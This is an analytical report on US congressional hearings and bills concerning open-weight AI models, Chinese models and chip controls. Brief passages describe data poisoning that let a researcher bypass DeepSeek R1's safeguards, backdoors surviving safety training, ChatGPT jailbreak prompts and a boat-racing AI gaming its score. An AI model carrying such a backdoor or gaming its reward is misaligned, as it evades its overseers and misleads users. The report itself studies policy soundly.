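Others want to limit the use of Chinese models in the United States. Krishnamoorthi's 2025 bill would keep them out of the federal government, and in July 2026 Bessent raised the milder idea of making companies tell customers when they use one. He also said the government could sanction Chinese developers that stole from American companies, but insisted that the administration supported open-source models, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). Another bill would combine the two approaches by promoting American open models and publicizing the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

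A restriction makes sense if Chinese models carry dangers that other models do not, and if testing cannot find them. Fist and Mahmood both cited research in which backdoors planted in models survived safety training. This shows that a developer could plant a lasting backdoor, but neither witness cited a case where a Chinese company had done so. Mahmood described only one real case, in which a lone Western researcher planted text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained R1 on it, and the researcher could then bypass R1's safeguards. An American model trained on the same repositories could have the same weakness, so a model's country of origin is an imperfect guide to its safety.

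An American ban on Chinese models would be difficult to enforce because anyone can rename or alter a downloaded model. A rule for federal agencies is more practical, since the government can require its suppliers to disclose which models they use. But even a perfectly enforced ban would not affect which models developers in Africa or South America choose, which was a large part of Ogles's concern. It could also leave American companies paying more than their foreign competitors for the same work.

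#### Tightening chip controls

Fist wanted to keep export controls because DeepSeek depended on American chips. At the June hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, attacked the Trump administration for allowing sales of advanced chips to China. He said a Republican-led bill to stop the sales had cleared committee but had not reached the House floor.

This policy depends on chips being the main constraint and on the controls working. Chan agreed that the controls had slowed China in the near term by limiting Chinese companies' computing power. But he listed smuggling and the use of computers abroad among the likely reasons those companies had stayed close behind. He also thought the controls had pushed China to build its own chip industry. Chinese-made chips made up 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90 percent before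 2023. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because Chinese leaders had wanted a domestic chip industry for decades.

Tighter chip controls may not do much about Chinese open models. Fist estimated that DeepSeek could have trained V3 on about 2,000 Nvidia chips in three months. Controls that keep China from building the largest data centers could still leave enough chips to train a model that is a few months behind the frontier and good enough for most customers. Chan argued that the chip shortage had also forced Chinese companies to make their models efficient, and that the resulting low running costs are a large part of the models' appeal abroad. The best argument for chip controls is that they protect the American lead at the frontier, but they are less likely to stop developers in other countries from choosing Chinese models such as Qwen.

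#### Acting against distillation

Mahmood asked Congress to set up an anti-distillation task force under the National Security Agency to share intelligence and advise companies on defenses. This could slow Chinese open models without restricting anyone's right to publish weights if distillation is as important as he thinks, but it would remove only one of several advantages if Toner is right. She warned that measures aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good, for example by blocking legitimate customers or taking staff away from detecting cyberattacks. She preferred defenses that would help against several threats, and asked the Justice Department to clarify that AI companies could cooperate on them without breaking antitrust law.

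China's government may change the competitiveness argument before Congress settles it. In July 2026, Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to technology from some of its top AI companies, according to Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026). If those limits covered new open-weight releases, American companies that rely on Chinese models would need another source of new models. That would strengthen the case for American open models, and a ban on Chinese ones would have much less effect.

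## How legislators, the press and other experts received the statements

At two hearings in 2023, senators asked witnesses directly about open release, and the answers differed from the witnesses' prepared statements. Witnesses can spend a page of a prepared statement on how much Chinese developers gain from distillation, or on which models are too dangerous to publish, but a senator has five or seven minutes to ask about everything the witnesses raised.

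### Blumenthal's question about LLaMA

Senator Blumenthal raised open models near the end of his subcommittee's hearing on July 25, 2023. He told Russell, Bengio and Amodei that open source was valuable but that people had already abused it. A group had altered Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make sexual images of people without their consent. He and Senator Hawley had also written to Meta about LLaMA, which he said the company had put out "with not much consideration of risk" before it leaked. Llama 2 had come with more documentation of safety work, but he suspected that business decisions were driving Meta's agenda. According to Hendrix's transcript, he then asked the witnesses, none of whom were from Meta, an open-ended question about "that phenomenon".

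Amodei's answer was clearer than his written statement, which had treated open models as one of several ways other people might get hold of a dangerous system. He said that small and medium-sized open models might do more good than harm, and that even the largest released so far carried "relatively limited" risks, but he worried about what the larger ones would be like in two to three years. Since a developer loses control of a model it publishes, he wanted senators to challenge supporters of open release to build safeguards that were harder to remove. His answer gave little support to Blumenthal's case against Meta, since LLaMA was among the models whose risks Amodei had just called limited, but Blumenthal did not ask him about that.

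Bengio said that only a "tiny minority" of open-source code was dangerous and that he had supported open source throughout his career. He asked the government to define a dangerous system, keep updating the definition, and make sure developers evaluated models carefully before releasing them. He then repeated a question from Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, who had asked whether people would allow open-source nuclear bombs if the bombs were software. Blumenthal called the comparison apt and mentioned that he was reading a biography of Robert Oppenheimer. He did not ask how to define a dangerous system, although Bengio's written statement had left that open and any licensing law would need a definition. Bengio also suggested that universities set up ethics boards to review AI research, as they do for medicine, but nobody followed up on that either.

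Russell took a stronger position than he had in writing on who should pay when a third party misuses a published model. He compared the publisher to a company selling enriched uranium in supermarkets, which could not escape liability by printing a warning on the packet. He admitted it was "not completely clear" exactly where the liability should lie, which a bill would have to settle. Blumenthal then invited closing comments.

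Bengio had suggested much earlier, in answer to a question about elections, that companies release no more large pretrained models. He was afraid that people would retrain published models to act as internet trolls or produce deepfakes. Blumenthal had asked for fixes, and after hearing this one he called on Russell, who complained that dozens of media coalitions were each writing their own standards for labeling AI content. Blumenthal concluded that all these points were reasons to create a single oversight body, which he had already said in his opening remarks that he wanted. Russell did support a new agency, so this didn't distort his views, but the conversation had moved on from Bengio's proposal about open weights.

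Hawley used Amodei's testimony in a way Amodei had not intended. Amodei's first recommendation was to secure the AI supply chain, which he meant to include trained models that someone might steal or release without control. Hawley asked where the chips were made and whether Congress should ban Chinese components. Amodei said he didn't know much about that and was more worried about "the other direction", meaning American technology ending up in the wrong hands. Hawley then brought up a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and concluded that Amodei's point about supply chains was "absolutely critical" and that the United States should decouple from China wherever it could.

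Hawley also said his nightmare was AI controlled by one, two or three corporations. Delangue had made a similar complaint to the House a month earlier to argue for openness. Hawley did not make that connection, and he had signed the letter criticizing Meta.

Responses to the testimony also left out some of the witnesses' caveats. Blumenthal told the panel that they all seemed to agree superhuman AI was perhaps "just a couple of years away". Bengio replied that his statement had given a range from a few years to a couple of decades. He also told senators that good regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of a hundred, and no one asked how he had calculated that figure.

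### Senators question LeCun

When LeCun testified before the Intelligence Committee on September 19, four of the eleven senators who asked questions asked about releasing models. The four did better than Blumenthal had in July, partly because they could question a defender of open release.

The chairman, Mark Warner, started with LeCun's claim that openness would democratize access to AI. He said it reminded him of the social media companies of the late 1990s, which had promised the same thing and put off adding guardrails. He asked how LeCun would provide both access and guardrails. LeCun repeated his written comparison with the internet but did not say what the guardrails would be.

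Another witness, Jeffrey Ding, gave Warner a more useful reply. He agreed that openness helped spread basic technology but was less convinced that it suited specific, powerful models. He thought OpenAI had struck a reasonable balance by letting researchers use its models through a paid connection while keeping the power to set rules.

Senator Martin Heinrich asked whether Meta's safety staff, or any developer's, could really tell if opening a model was a good idea. LeCun's prepared statement had not mentioned Llama 2, and this question finally brought out how Meta had decided to release it. He said the company had:

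- removed the most toxic material from the training data;
- had a separate group spend thousands of hours trying to make the model misbehave;
- let hackers at the DEF CON security conference attack it;
- offered rewards to people who reported weaknesses after release.

The separate group was part of Meta, so the testing was internal. LeCun also said that open language models had existed for three years and that "the harm has not materialized so far", though a developer cannot see how people use private copies.

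His account of the first LLaMA had a bigger gap, because he did not mention that the model had leaked. He said that Meta had limited it to researchers and had vetted everyone who could download it. Heinrich's questioning ended there, and no other senator brings up the leak in the Senate Intelligence Committee's printed record.

James Lankford came closest to testing LeCun's claim that openness would keep America ahead. When LeCun told him that Meta did not operate in China, Lankford asked whether the Chinese company Alibaba was nonetheless a cloud partner of Meta's. LeCun said that Alibaba had installed Llama 2 and was offering it to customers outside China, "and so I don't know". LeCun's statement had not included any such example of a Chinese company building a business on American weights.

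Lankford then turned to Ding, who said an open system of innovation would always favor the United States in the long run. Lankford asked what that was based on. Ding cited the relaxation of export controls on satellites, and Lankford objected that satellites were a mature technology by then, while AI was still at "ground zero". Senator Michael Bennet agreed with Lankford and added that weak controls had helped China catch up in space. This was one of the few times at either hearing that a member asked for the evidence behind a prediction and then challenged it.

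Jon Ossoff, the last to question LeCun, said he was not sure what LeCun was proposing and asked whether he wanted a law requiring open models or only thought them preferable. LeCun said that openness should be neither mandatory nor "regulated out of existence". His main request was for Congress to keep open release legal, but a reader could easily have missed this because his written statement also asked for common standards.

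His written statement had conceded that some models should stay closed, but he then went further in his answer to Ossoff. He said that future AI assistants would hold all human knowledge and that such a system "cannot be proprietary; it's too dangerous". The two positions are consistent if he meant that only the basic model must be open, with closed products built on top, and he did draw that distinction. But a senator who remembered only the oral answer would have thought his position more absolute than it was in writing.

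Warner returned to the subject at the end of the hearing and said he was undecided between open and closed models. He supported part of LeCun's case, noting that people had quickly found prompts that got around the safeguards of ChatGPT, a closed product. He saw this as a reason to let more outsiders test models, but he doubted that companies alone should weigh the risks. LeCun answered that this was why governments regulate products such as driver-assistance systems and medical software. Warner replied that Congress had done nothing about social media. No senator asked which transparency rules Meta would accept, although the statement included an offer to discuss them.

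Warner also misremembered one of Ding's examples. Ding had described an AI system that was supposed to steer a boat through a race but learned to score points by crashing. Warner recalled it as a program for destroying "as many bad guys as possible" and compared it with HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. His staff reminded him what Ding had said, and he corrected himself a few minutes later.

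### Altman's two answers on licensing

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman told Blumenthal's subcommittee that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for the "development and release" of models above a threshold of capability. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, quotes him as also saying there that a new law should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source models and researchers working at a smaller scale. Under these two suggestions, the most powerful models, open or closed, would have needed approval, while small open models would have been exempt.

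Members were friendly to Altman. Blumenthal said he had been constructive in pointing out the dangers of AI. Blumenthal's first question was about "nutrition labels" showing users how accurate a model was, which Altman called a great idea. Later, when Altman proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licenses, Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run it. By July, Blumenthal listed licensing first among the standards on which he saw bipartisan agreement forming, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. Altman's support may have made that easier to say, but Blumenthal could have reached the idea without him.

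Blumenthal misread Altman on one point. He quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman talked about jobs and did not correct him. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, objected that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Blumenthal then went back to Altman, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the May hearing.

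On May 8, 2025, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, now chaired by Ted Cruz. Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to follow Europe and require prior government approval for AI. Altman said it would be "disastrous". Asked whether self-regulation was enough, he said some policy was good but could easily go too far.

These answers are not exact opposites, because Altman's 2023 proposal covered only the most capable models and Cruz was asking about a heavy-handed system. But a license to release a model is a form of prior approval. Each answer supported something the chair already wanted, which was an oversight body for Blumenthal and, for Cruz, the lighter approach behind the "sandbox" bill he had announced in his opening remarks. By Cruz's hearing, which followed DeepSeek's R1, senators were also discussing AI as a race with China, and OpenAI was three months away from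 publishing gpt-oss-120b, which an approval requirement could have delayed.

The year matters when citing Altman's testimony on licensing, because what he said in 2023 still helps people who want limits on open release, while what he said in 2025 helps their opponents.

### What written answers add

Questions for the record should make up for some of the limits of live questioning, because witnesses have time to look things up and members have more than seven minutes, but committees have used them unevenly.

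| Hearing | Who answered in writing | Printed answers |
|---|---|---|
| May 16, 2023, Senate Judiciary | Altman | 11 pages to four senators, plus a 60-page attachment |
| May 16, 2023, Senate Judiciary | Marcus | 6 pages to three senators |
| May 16, 2023, Senate Judiciary | Christina Montgomery, IBM | 3 pages to two senators |
| June 22, 2023, House Science | Delangue | 7 pages |
| July 25, 2023, Senate Judiciary | Nobody | None listed |
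| September 19, 2023, Senate Intelligence | Meta | 10 pages |
| May 8, 2025, Senate Commerce | Altman | About 9 pages to nine senators |

The procedure lets members who had no turn at the hearing ask questions. Thom Tillis did not sit on Blumenthal's subcommittee and was not listed among the senators present in May 2023, but he sent Altman questions and the committee printed the replies. More questioners do not necessarily mean fuller answers. Altman's replies averaged nearly three pages per senator in 2023 and about one page in 2025.

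Written answers after a hearing can also draw on people who know more than the witness. LeCun declined several questions about law, including one on a bill to make companies test their AI for bias, and offered three times to put senators in touch with colleagues or experts. Meta supplied the printed answers on January 12, 2024, almost four months after the hearing. A company's policy staff can probably answer a question about a bill better than a scientist can, but they can also have lawyers clear every sentence, and senators can't interrupt them as they could a witness.

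At the end of the September hearing, Senator Angus King asked the witnesses for a list of problems that Congress should address, because he could not write legislation without knowing what it was meant to solve. Ding and Benjamin Jensen both said they would send the committee ideas. The published hearing volume contains Meta's answers but nothing from Ding or Jensen. They may have replied privately, in which case only a few senators would have seen their ideas.

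The July hearing left the largest gap in the written record. Blumenthal kept the record open for two weeks and said he might send questions, but its contents page lists no answers. No one obtained a written definition of a dangerous model from Bengio or a written explanation from Russell of how liability should be divided. Amodei had said he would need to follow up with the exact size of Google's stake in his company, but the contents page lists no follow-up from him.

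A long hearing record is not necessarily thorough. The record of the May 2023 hearing runs to more than 1,480 pages, but a single report from an advocacy group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, takes up 1,266 of them. A letter from Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, comes after it, on page 1,466.

### Press coverage and an outside study

Earlier press coverage influenced these hearings. Hawley took his questions about Google's investment in Anthropic from press reports, including one in the Financial Times. He also spent much of a later turn on a Wall Street Journal article about Kenyan workers who had screened violent material for OpenAI. That article is the only extra document listed in the July volume. News stories can apparently prompt senators' questions as effectively as written testimony, at least when they concern misconduct by a large company.

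The press also determines what outsiders can read while the issue is current. Hendrix published a transcript of the July hearing in Tech Policy Press four days later, whereas the government's printed volume is dated 2024. Both versions contain errors. In the Tech Policy Press transcript, Amodei appears to say that "philanthropic", rather than Anthropic, is worried about biological weapons, and the official version misspells the name of Bengio's institute. It is safer to compare the two, or watch the video, before quoting a hearing on a technical point.

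The most systematic outside criticism comes from Leach, who studied the six "Oversight of A.I." hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them into themes, while writing memos on which beliefs about AI the participants shared. For the coding, Leach drew on two older ideas, that people can exercise power by shaping what others see as their own interests and that general beliefs about technology affect how governments treat a new technology.

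Leach found that participants shared the beliefs that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were building it in line with American values. Leach argues that industry witnesses promoted these beliefs, that senators adopted them, and that together they made strong regulation look pointless or even un-American and distracted from present harms.

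The study hardly discusses open models, but all three beliefs matter for them. If AI is inevitable, there is little reason to withhold weights. William Dally of Nvidia told senators that AI could no longer be contained because anyone could easily send the software around the world. Montgomery asked Congress to regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself, which would also leave open release unrestricted. Delangue made a similar request.

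The evidence that senators took these beliefs from industry is weaker. Leach notes that Senator Cory Booker used the same genie metaphor as Dally, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so he cannot have picked it up from Dally's testimony. Leach also says that senators dropped the industry's hedges about future benefits, and quotes Blumenthal on curing cancer and stopping climate change. But in Hendrix's transcript, Blumenthal calls these uses "potentially productive" in his next sentence. His claim about superhuman AI in that hearing is the clearer case of a dropped hedge, because it exaggerated how close the danger was.

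Altman and Blumenthal had both endorsed licensing, which would limit the companies' power because a regulator could refuse them a license. Leach therefore goes too far in saying that neither man would consider regulation that slowed AI or limited that power.

Leach's witness count also has problems. Leach writes that the technology industry was overwhelmingly represented, with ten of sixteen participants, but the study covers 21. Its appendix labels eight of the 21 as technology industry only and three more as mixed, and two others used to work in the industry. One of the mixed cases is Bengio, who asked for tighter limits on access than Amodei did.

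Some of these difficulties come with the method. The paper mentions no second coder, so there is no check on whether another reader would have sorted the passages the same way. It does not report how often each theme came up, and it uses quotations chosen to illustrate the themes. It also covers only one subcommittee, under one party's control. Warner compared open AI with early social media, which was the kind of resistance to industry language that Leach was looking for, but he did so in a different committee.

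The study's account of senators' beliefs also relies on quotations from five senators, all Democrats. It does not quote Hawley, the senior Republican at these hearings, who told the July panel that he had no interest in the companies' profits and called corporate control of AI the true nightmare.

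## From testimony to bill text

The text of a bill is better evidence of a witness's influence than praise at a hearing, because a senator can praise an idea and never act on it. For open-weight models, the best bill to examine is the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, because witnesses commented on a draft before its sponsor introduced it. A House Energy and Commerce subcommittee discussed the draft on June 30, 2026. Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced it as H.R. 10152 on August 27, and the subcommittee approved it on September 1.

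### What matching words can prove

The basic method is to compare a draft with the testimony about it and with the next version of the bill. The most convincing evidence of influence would be an unusual request by a witness that was missing from the draft and from earlier public documents, then appeared in the bill in similar words. A vague request is much weaker evidence, because if a witness asks Congress to support American innovation and the bill does so, the sponsor probably agreed already.

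Evans's draft was public before the hearing, so the hearing cannot have been the source of the idea. A witness could still have influenced the draft in another way. Neil Chilson, who testified on June 30, is head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. Two years earlier, Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, had responded to NTIA's request for public input on open weights. NTIA is part of the Commerce Department, and anyone drafting a bill about Commerce and open models could have read that comment.

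Witnesses and drafters may also draw on the same source. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 already had a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI, as the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* describes. If testimony and a bill both repeated the plan, they would match even if neither had influenced the other.

Some possible shared sources are not public. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the White House does not plan to publish its framework for cooperating with AI companies before they release certain models. The framework includes a statement that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models after release. If a bill contained a similar assurance, outsiders could not tell whether its drafters had taken it from the framework.

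Conversations between congressional staff and outside groups usually leave no public record unless somebody describes them. APCO, an association for people who run emergency communications, described discussions about another House bill, which would have NTIA study how AI affects the security of telecommunications networks. APCO's *House Subcommittee Advances Bill to Study Impacts of AI* reports that Representative August Pfluger offered an amendment after discussions with interested groups. The amendment included APCO's suggestion that the study specifically cover alerting networks and the networks public safety agencies use. The subcommittee adopted the amendment.

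There is unlikely to be a much more direct link between an outside request and bill text, but APCO traces this one to discussions, not testimony. The account is also APCO's own, and an association has a reason to tell its members that its suggestions succeed.

It is easier to show that testimony failed to change a bill than that it succeeded. If a witness asks for a provision and the next version of the bill leaves it out, the request failed for that version, whatever people said in private.

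### The draft before the hearing

The House Energy and Commerce Committee announced the June hearing a week ahead. Its announcement, *Chairmen Guthrie and Bilirakis Announce Legislative Hearing on American Economic Competitiveness* (2026), lists the Open-Source AI Leadership Act under Evans's name. In opening remarks prepared before the witnesses testified, subcommittee chair Gus Bilirakis said he looked forward to "moving these bills swiftly through the committee process" (*Chairman Bilirakis Delivers Opening Statement at CMT Hearing*, 2026).

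The draft therefore had a title, a sponsor and the chairman's support before any witness spoke. *Written Testimony* (Isler, 2026) shows that it also already gave the Commerce Department a role. In it, Jedidah Isler, chief science officer of the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit science policy organization, called the draft valuable because it could clarify that role. The bill Evans introduced two months later had the same title, sponsor and lead department.

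### What H.R. 10152 would do

The bill's official purpose, as quoted on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup (*H.R. 10152 (119th)*, 2026), is to have the Commerce Department encourage people to use "American open artificial intelligence models". The longest public description, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026), divides the department's work into promoting American models and examining foreign ones.

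To promote American models, Commerce would identify barriers that keep people from adopting them, coordinate with American companies, including start-ups, and develop policies to help them compete at home and abroad. For models from foreign adversaries, it would assess:

- risks to Americans' personal and proprietary information;
- supply-chain security;
- accuracy and censorship;
- safeguards against misuse;
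- threats involving chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or other national security capabilities.

Commerce would then publish its findings, along with a comparison of the foreign and American models' use, cost, capabilities and performance. The comparison could be useful because existing figures on the capabilities and use of Chinese models are uneven. Although Commerce could not count private copies, it could ask companies which models they run.

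Evans's office mentions no licensing requirement, ban on Chinese models or new funding in the bill. A company that relies on Alibaba's Qwen could keep using it, though its customers might read a critical government report about the model. The bill is therefore much milder than Krishnamoorthi's 2025 proposal to keep Chinese models out of federal agencies.

#### Which models qualify

The bill's promotional half depends on the term "qualified open model". Evans's office says this means a model that U.S. persons developed and made available. The definition excludes models developed or made available by "covered nations" or entities they control. In federal defense procurement law, "covered nations" are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

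OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would presumably qualify and Qwen would not. A French company's model would fall between the two groups, because it is neither American nor from an adversary. Since a Chinese company is not a U.S. person anyway, the exclusion probably matters most for American subsidiaries, which can count as U.S. persons under many federal laws even when the parent company is foreign. Whether it applied to them would depend largely on what "control" means, because companies such as Alibaba are not simply branches of the Chinese government.

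Fine-tuned models are harder to classify. Suppose an American start-up downloads Qwen, trains it further on medical text and publishes the result. An American company made the new version available, but Alibaba did most of the development. Such cases will be common. Kyle Chan told the House China committee that developers were basing more new models on Chinese models than on American ones. If the start-up's version qualifies, Commerce could promote a model with the same hidden faults it is supposed to look for in Qwen. If it does not qualify, Commerce will need some way to trace which model another was built from, which people can conceal by renaming files.

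The summary from Evans's office also does not specify how much a developer must publish. The title uses "open-source", while the official purpose uses only "open". Most popular American open-weight models would not count as open-source in the strict sense, so sponsors who want American models widely used have a reason to prefer the looser meaning.

### What Isler asked for

One paragraph of Isler's 11-page statement is about open models. She wrote that they could speed up research, competition, adoption by small businesses and scientific discovery. She also warned that they could increase cyber and biosecurity risks if capabilities spread "faster than institutions can respond". She wanted policy to move beyond the choice between open and closed models, and to preserve American openness while investing in evaluation, incident response, secure deployment and technical measurement.

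Isler then supported the draft without requesting any changes to its wording, so any changes Evans made over the summer did not come from an amendment in her statement. Her general requests partly match the bill he introduced. The bill's assessments of safeguards and biological threats are a kind of evaluation, but they apply to foreign adversaries' models, while Isler warned about open models in general. Based on the summary, that part of the bill would not cover an American model that helped someone make a pathogen, which was also within her concern.

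Isler's more demanding test for all the bills on the agenda was whether each would strengthen the people and institutions that support American technology. She thought a commission or study could help if somebody acted on its recommendations. She also reported that 10,109 experts with doctorates in science and related fields had left federal jobs the previous year, 14 percent of the total. Commerce would need people like them to test a Chinese model for censorship or weak safeguards. Evans's summary assigns the department a good deal of technical work without specifying who would do it.

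### Evans's question to Chilson

At the hearing, Evans asked Chilson how China had got ahead in open-source AI, and made most of his own case in the question. According to the excerpts in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *CMT Subcommittee Holds Legislative Hearing on American Economic Competitiveness* (2026), he said China was dominating the race. He expected it to steal American intellectual property, copy the technology at lower cost and take America's share of the world market with subsidized products. He also said Chinese law required backdoors that the government and army could use to manipulate the technology.

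Chilson replied that the Chinese had got ahead partly "because they had no alternative". He said they could not keep up with America's frontier models, while American companies made "the most amazing, closed models". In other words, a company that cannot sell the best model may give away a slightly worse one to attract users.

This answer supports Evans's view that China leads in open models, but in the published excerpt Chilson does not comment on the backdoors or subsidies Evans raised. Chilson's claim that Chinese companies could not keep up is fair for the very best models, although most estimates put them only four to eight months behind in early 2026. The claim doesn't explain why Meta and OpenAI, which had plenty of money and skilled staff, had published weights.

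The answer also raises a problem for the bill. Chan had argued in April that American companies keep their best models closed because closed models sell well. If so, removing barriers to adoption would give them little reason to publish better open models.

The bill's concern with foreign supply chains and Americans' data resembles what Evans, its sponsor, said in the exchange. He was repeating the reasons for his own draft, but a researcher who used a keyword search to find the same themes in the hearing and the bill might credit the witness. The committee's Republican majority chose which excerpts to publish, so this exchange may look more important than it seemed at the hearing.

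| H.R. 10152, as Evans's office describes it | Isler's written statement | Published exchange between Evans and Chilson |
|---|---|---|
| Find barriers to American open models and help them compete | Preserve openness and innovation; names no barrier | Chilson says American companies excel at closed models |
| Assess misuse safeguards and weapons-related threats in adversaries' models | Warns of cyber and biosecurity risks from open models generally | Not discussed |
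| Assess risks to data and supply chains | Not raised for open models | Evans raises theft and backdoors himself |
| Publish a comparison of foreign and American models | Invest in technical measurement | Evans asks why China is ahead |
| Count only American models as qualified | Not raised | Not discussed |
| No mention of incident response | Invest in it | Not discussed |

### What changed between June and September

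The most visible changes were procedural, as the draft gained a number, an official introduction date and a subcommittee's approval. Evans's announcement of the vote names no witness and lists no changes from the June draft, so it isn't evidence that testimony altered particular clauses. It also doesn't rule out edits that followed private conversations over the summer. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter that Nvidia published in July, asked policymakers to expand start-ups' and researchers' access to computing power, but Evans's summary includes no such measure.

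Written answers had little time to affect the vote. The committee keeps the record open for months after a hearing, so Isler's answer to a question sent in mid-July could have arrived as late as mid-November, about ten weeks after the subcommittee approved the bill.

The rest of the June agenda offers a rough check on whether Isler's support mattered. She discussed nine of the ten bills by name and said favorable things about eight of them. Her sharpest criticism was of the ninth, the PROTECT USA Act, a response to European rules on companies' environmental and social responsibilities. She feared it would catch American companies in "a legal and commercial trap", since they would face risks abroad for ignoring foreign law and at home for obeying it.

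The House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026) shows which of them came up for a vote on September 1. Six of the ten June bills were on the list, including the PROTECT USA Act. Four that Isler had supported were missing:

- the National Commission on Robotics Act;
- the United States Leadership in Immersive Technology Act;
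- the BEDROCK Act, on biomanufacturing;
- the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, on screening orders for synthetic genes.

According to *US House panel advances bills on AI, supply chains, corporate duty restrictions* (Dress and Whitford, 2026), the subcommittee approved measures against foreign sustainability requirements along with the open-source bill. So it advanced the bill Isler liked least and did not vote that day on four she had praised. Ten bills are too few to prove much, and the four may have had problems unrelated to the witnesses. But her support was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a place on the September list.

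Isler, however, wrote that the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology had "produced and catalyzed" the biotechnology proposals, and she considered this strong evidence that such commissions can work. A commission's influence is easier to trace than that of a witness commenting on a finished draft, because the commission publishes its recommendations before members draft bills.

### Where the bill stands

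H.R. 10152 still needed the approval of the full Energy and Commerce Committee after September 1. PolicySoup's page for the bill lists it at the committee stage but records no committee activity, not even the September vote. The site may be slow to update, so the page is weak evidence that nothing has happened since.

The House had been slow to act on AI bills that were further along. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17. A subcommittee approved the bill five days after it was introduced, which shows that Bilirakis kept his promise to move quickly but gives little indication of whether the bill will become law.

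### The Hawley-Blumenthal framework of 2023

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework for an AI law in September 2023, after their subcommittee held hearings in May and July. The testimony could have shaped the framework, and several of its proposals match what witnesses had asked for.

The framework would create an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models (its example is GPT-4) or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents. The framework would also let people sue AI companies and would restrict transfers of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries.

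Most of these proposals had at least one other possible source:

| Proposal | Earlier testimony | Another possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing by an independent body | Altman in May; Russell and Bengio in July | Blumenthal called for an oversight body as he opened the July hearing |
| Testing before deployment | Altman and Amodei | Seven companies' voluntary promises to the White House, four days before the July hearing |
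| A right to sue | Bengio asked for liability incentives | Blumenthal suggested lawsuits to the July witnesses |
| No Section 230 immunity for AI | None of the three July statements centered on it | The senators' own bill of June 2023 |
| Limits on sending models to adversaries | Amodei warned of theft and uncontrolled release | Hawley's long-standing concern with China |

(Section 230 is the law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.)

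Licensing is the provision most likely to have been influenced by testimony. Altman had proposed it at a public hearing of the senators' subcommittee four months before the framework appeared, and support from a company that would need a license must have been useful to them. But three witnesses asked for roughly the same thing, which makes it harder to tell which one mattered, or whether the senators invited them because they expected that answer.

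The framework calls for "safety brakes" on AI in high-risk situations, an unusual term that Microsoft had used in a policy paper that May. The drafters probably knew it from the paper or from talking to the company, though others could have used it too. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, didn't testify to the subcommittee until September 12, a few days after the senators had published their framework. Someone who compared the framework only with the 2023 hearings could easily conclude, wrongly, that the term came from his testimony.

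The framework has no separate rule for open-weight models, and it leaves out the witnesses' proposals that would have restricted such models most. Bengio wanted only license holders to receive the code and trained weights of models above his threshold, and Russell wanted developers to be able to shut down every copy of a system. Under the framework, a company could presumably have published a powerful model if it had a license and met the conditions.

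The limits on transfers could still have applied to open models. Publishing a model's weights makes them available to anyone, including people in China, so a strict ban on transferring advanced models would also ban publishing them. The framework did not specify whether publication counts as a transfer. The question was important for Meta, which had released Llama 2 in July. The senators had also written to the company about the first LLaMA.

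The two senators were still promoting the framework at their September 2024 hearing. A year later they introduced the narrower Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing program for advanced AI in the Department of Energy. The bill is closer to Amodei's request for testing than to Bengio's plan for licenses, but it came after two more years of hearings, model releases and lobbying, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Amodei's testimony shaped it.

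### Open weights in the Great American AI Act

The Great American AI Act, a much larger discussion draft, was public by June 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, both published documents on it. Its first title deals with frontier AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office lists defined terms including "frontier developer", "critical safety incident" and "independent verification organization".

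According to FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, the draft would let the government's cybersecurity agency give grants to maintainers of widely used open-source software for patches, maintenance and security audits. "Open source" here means ordinary software, such as the programs that run web servers. The grants could make AI systems safer indirectly, but they are not a policy on whether companies should publish models.

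FedScoop reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would evaluate how well companies protect the weights of their models, which is nearly the opposite of releasing them openly. The table of contents in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* lists that study alongside one on open-source software security in section 321. The study fits Amodei's testimony, since he warned in 2023 about theft of trained models, but it would fit almost any company's concerns about theft. It has little bearing on weights that a developer has chosen to give away.

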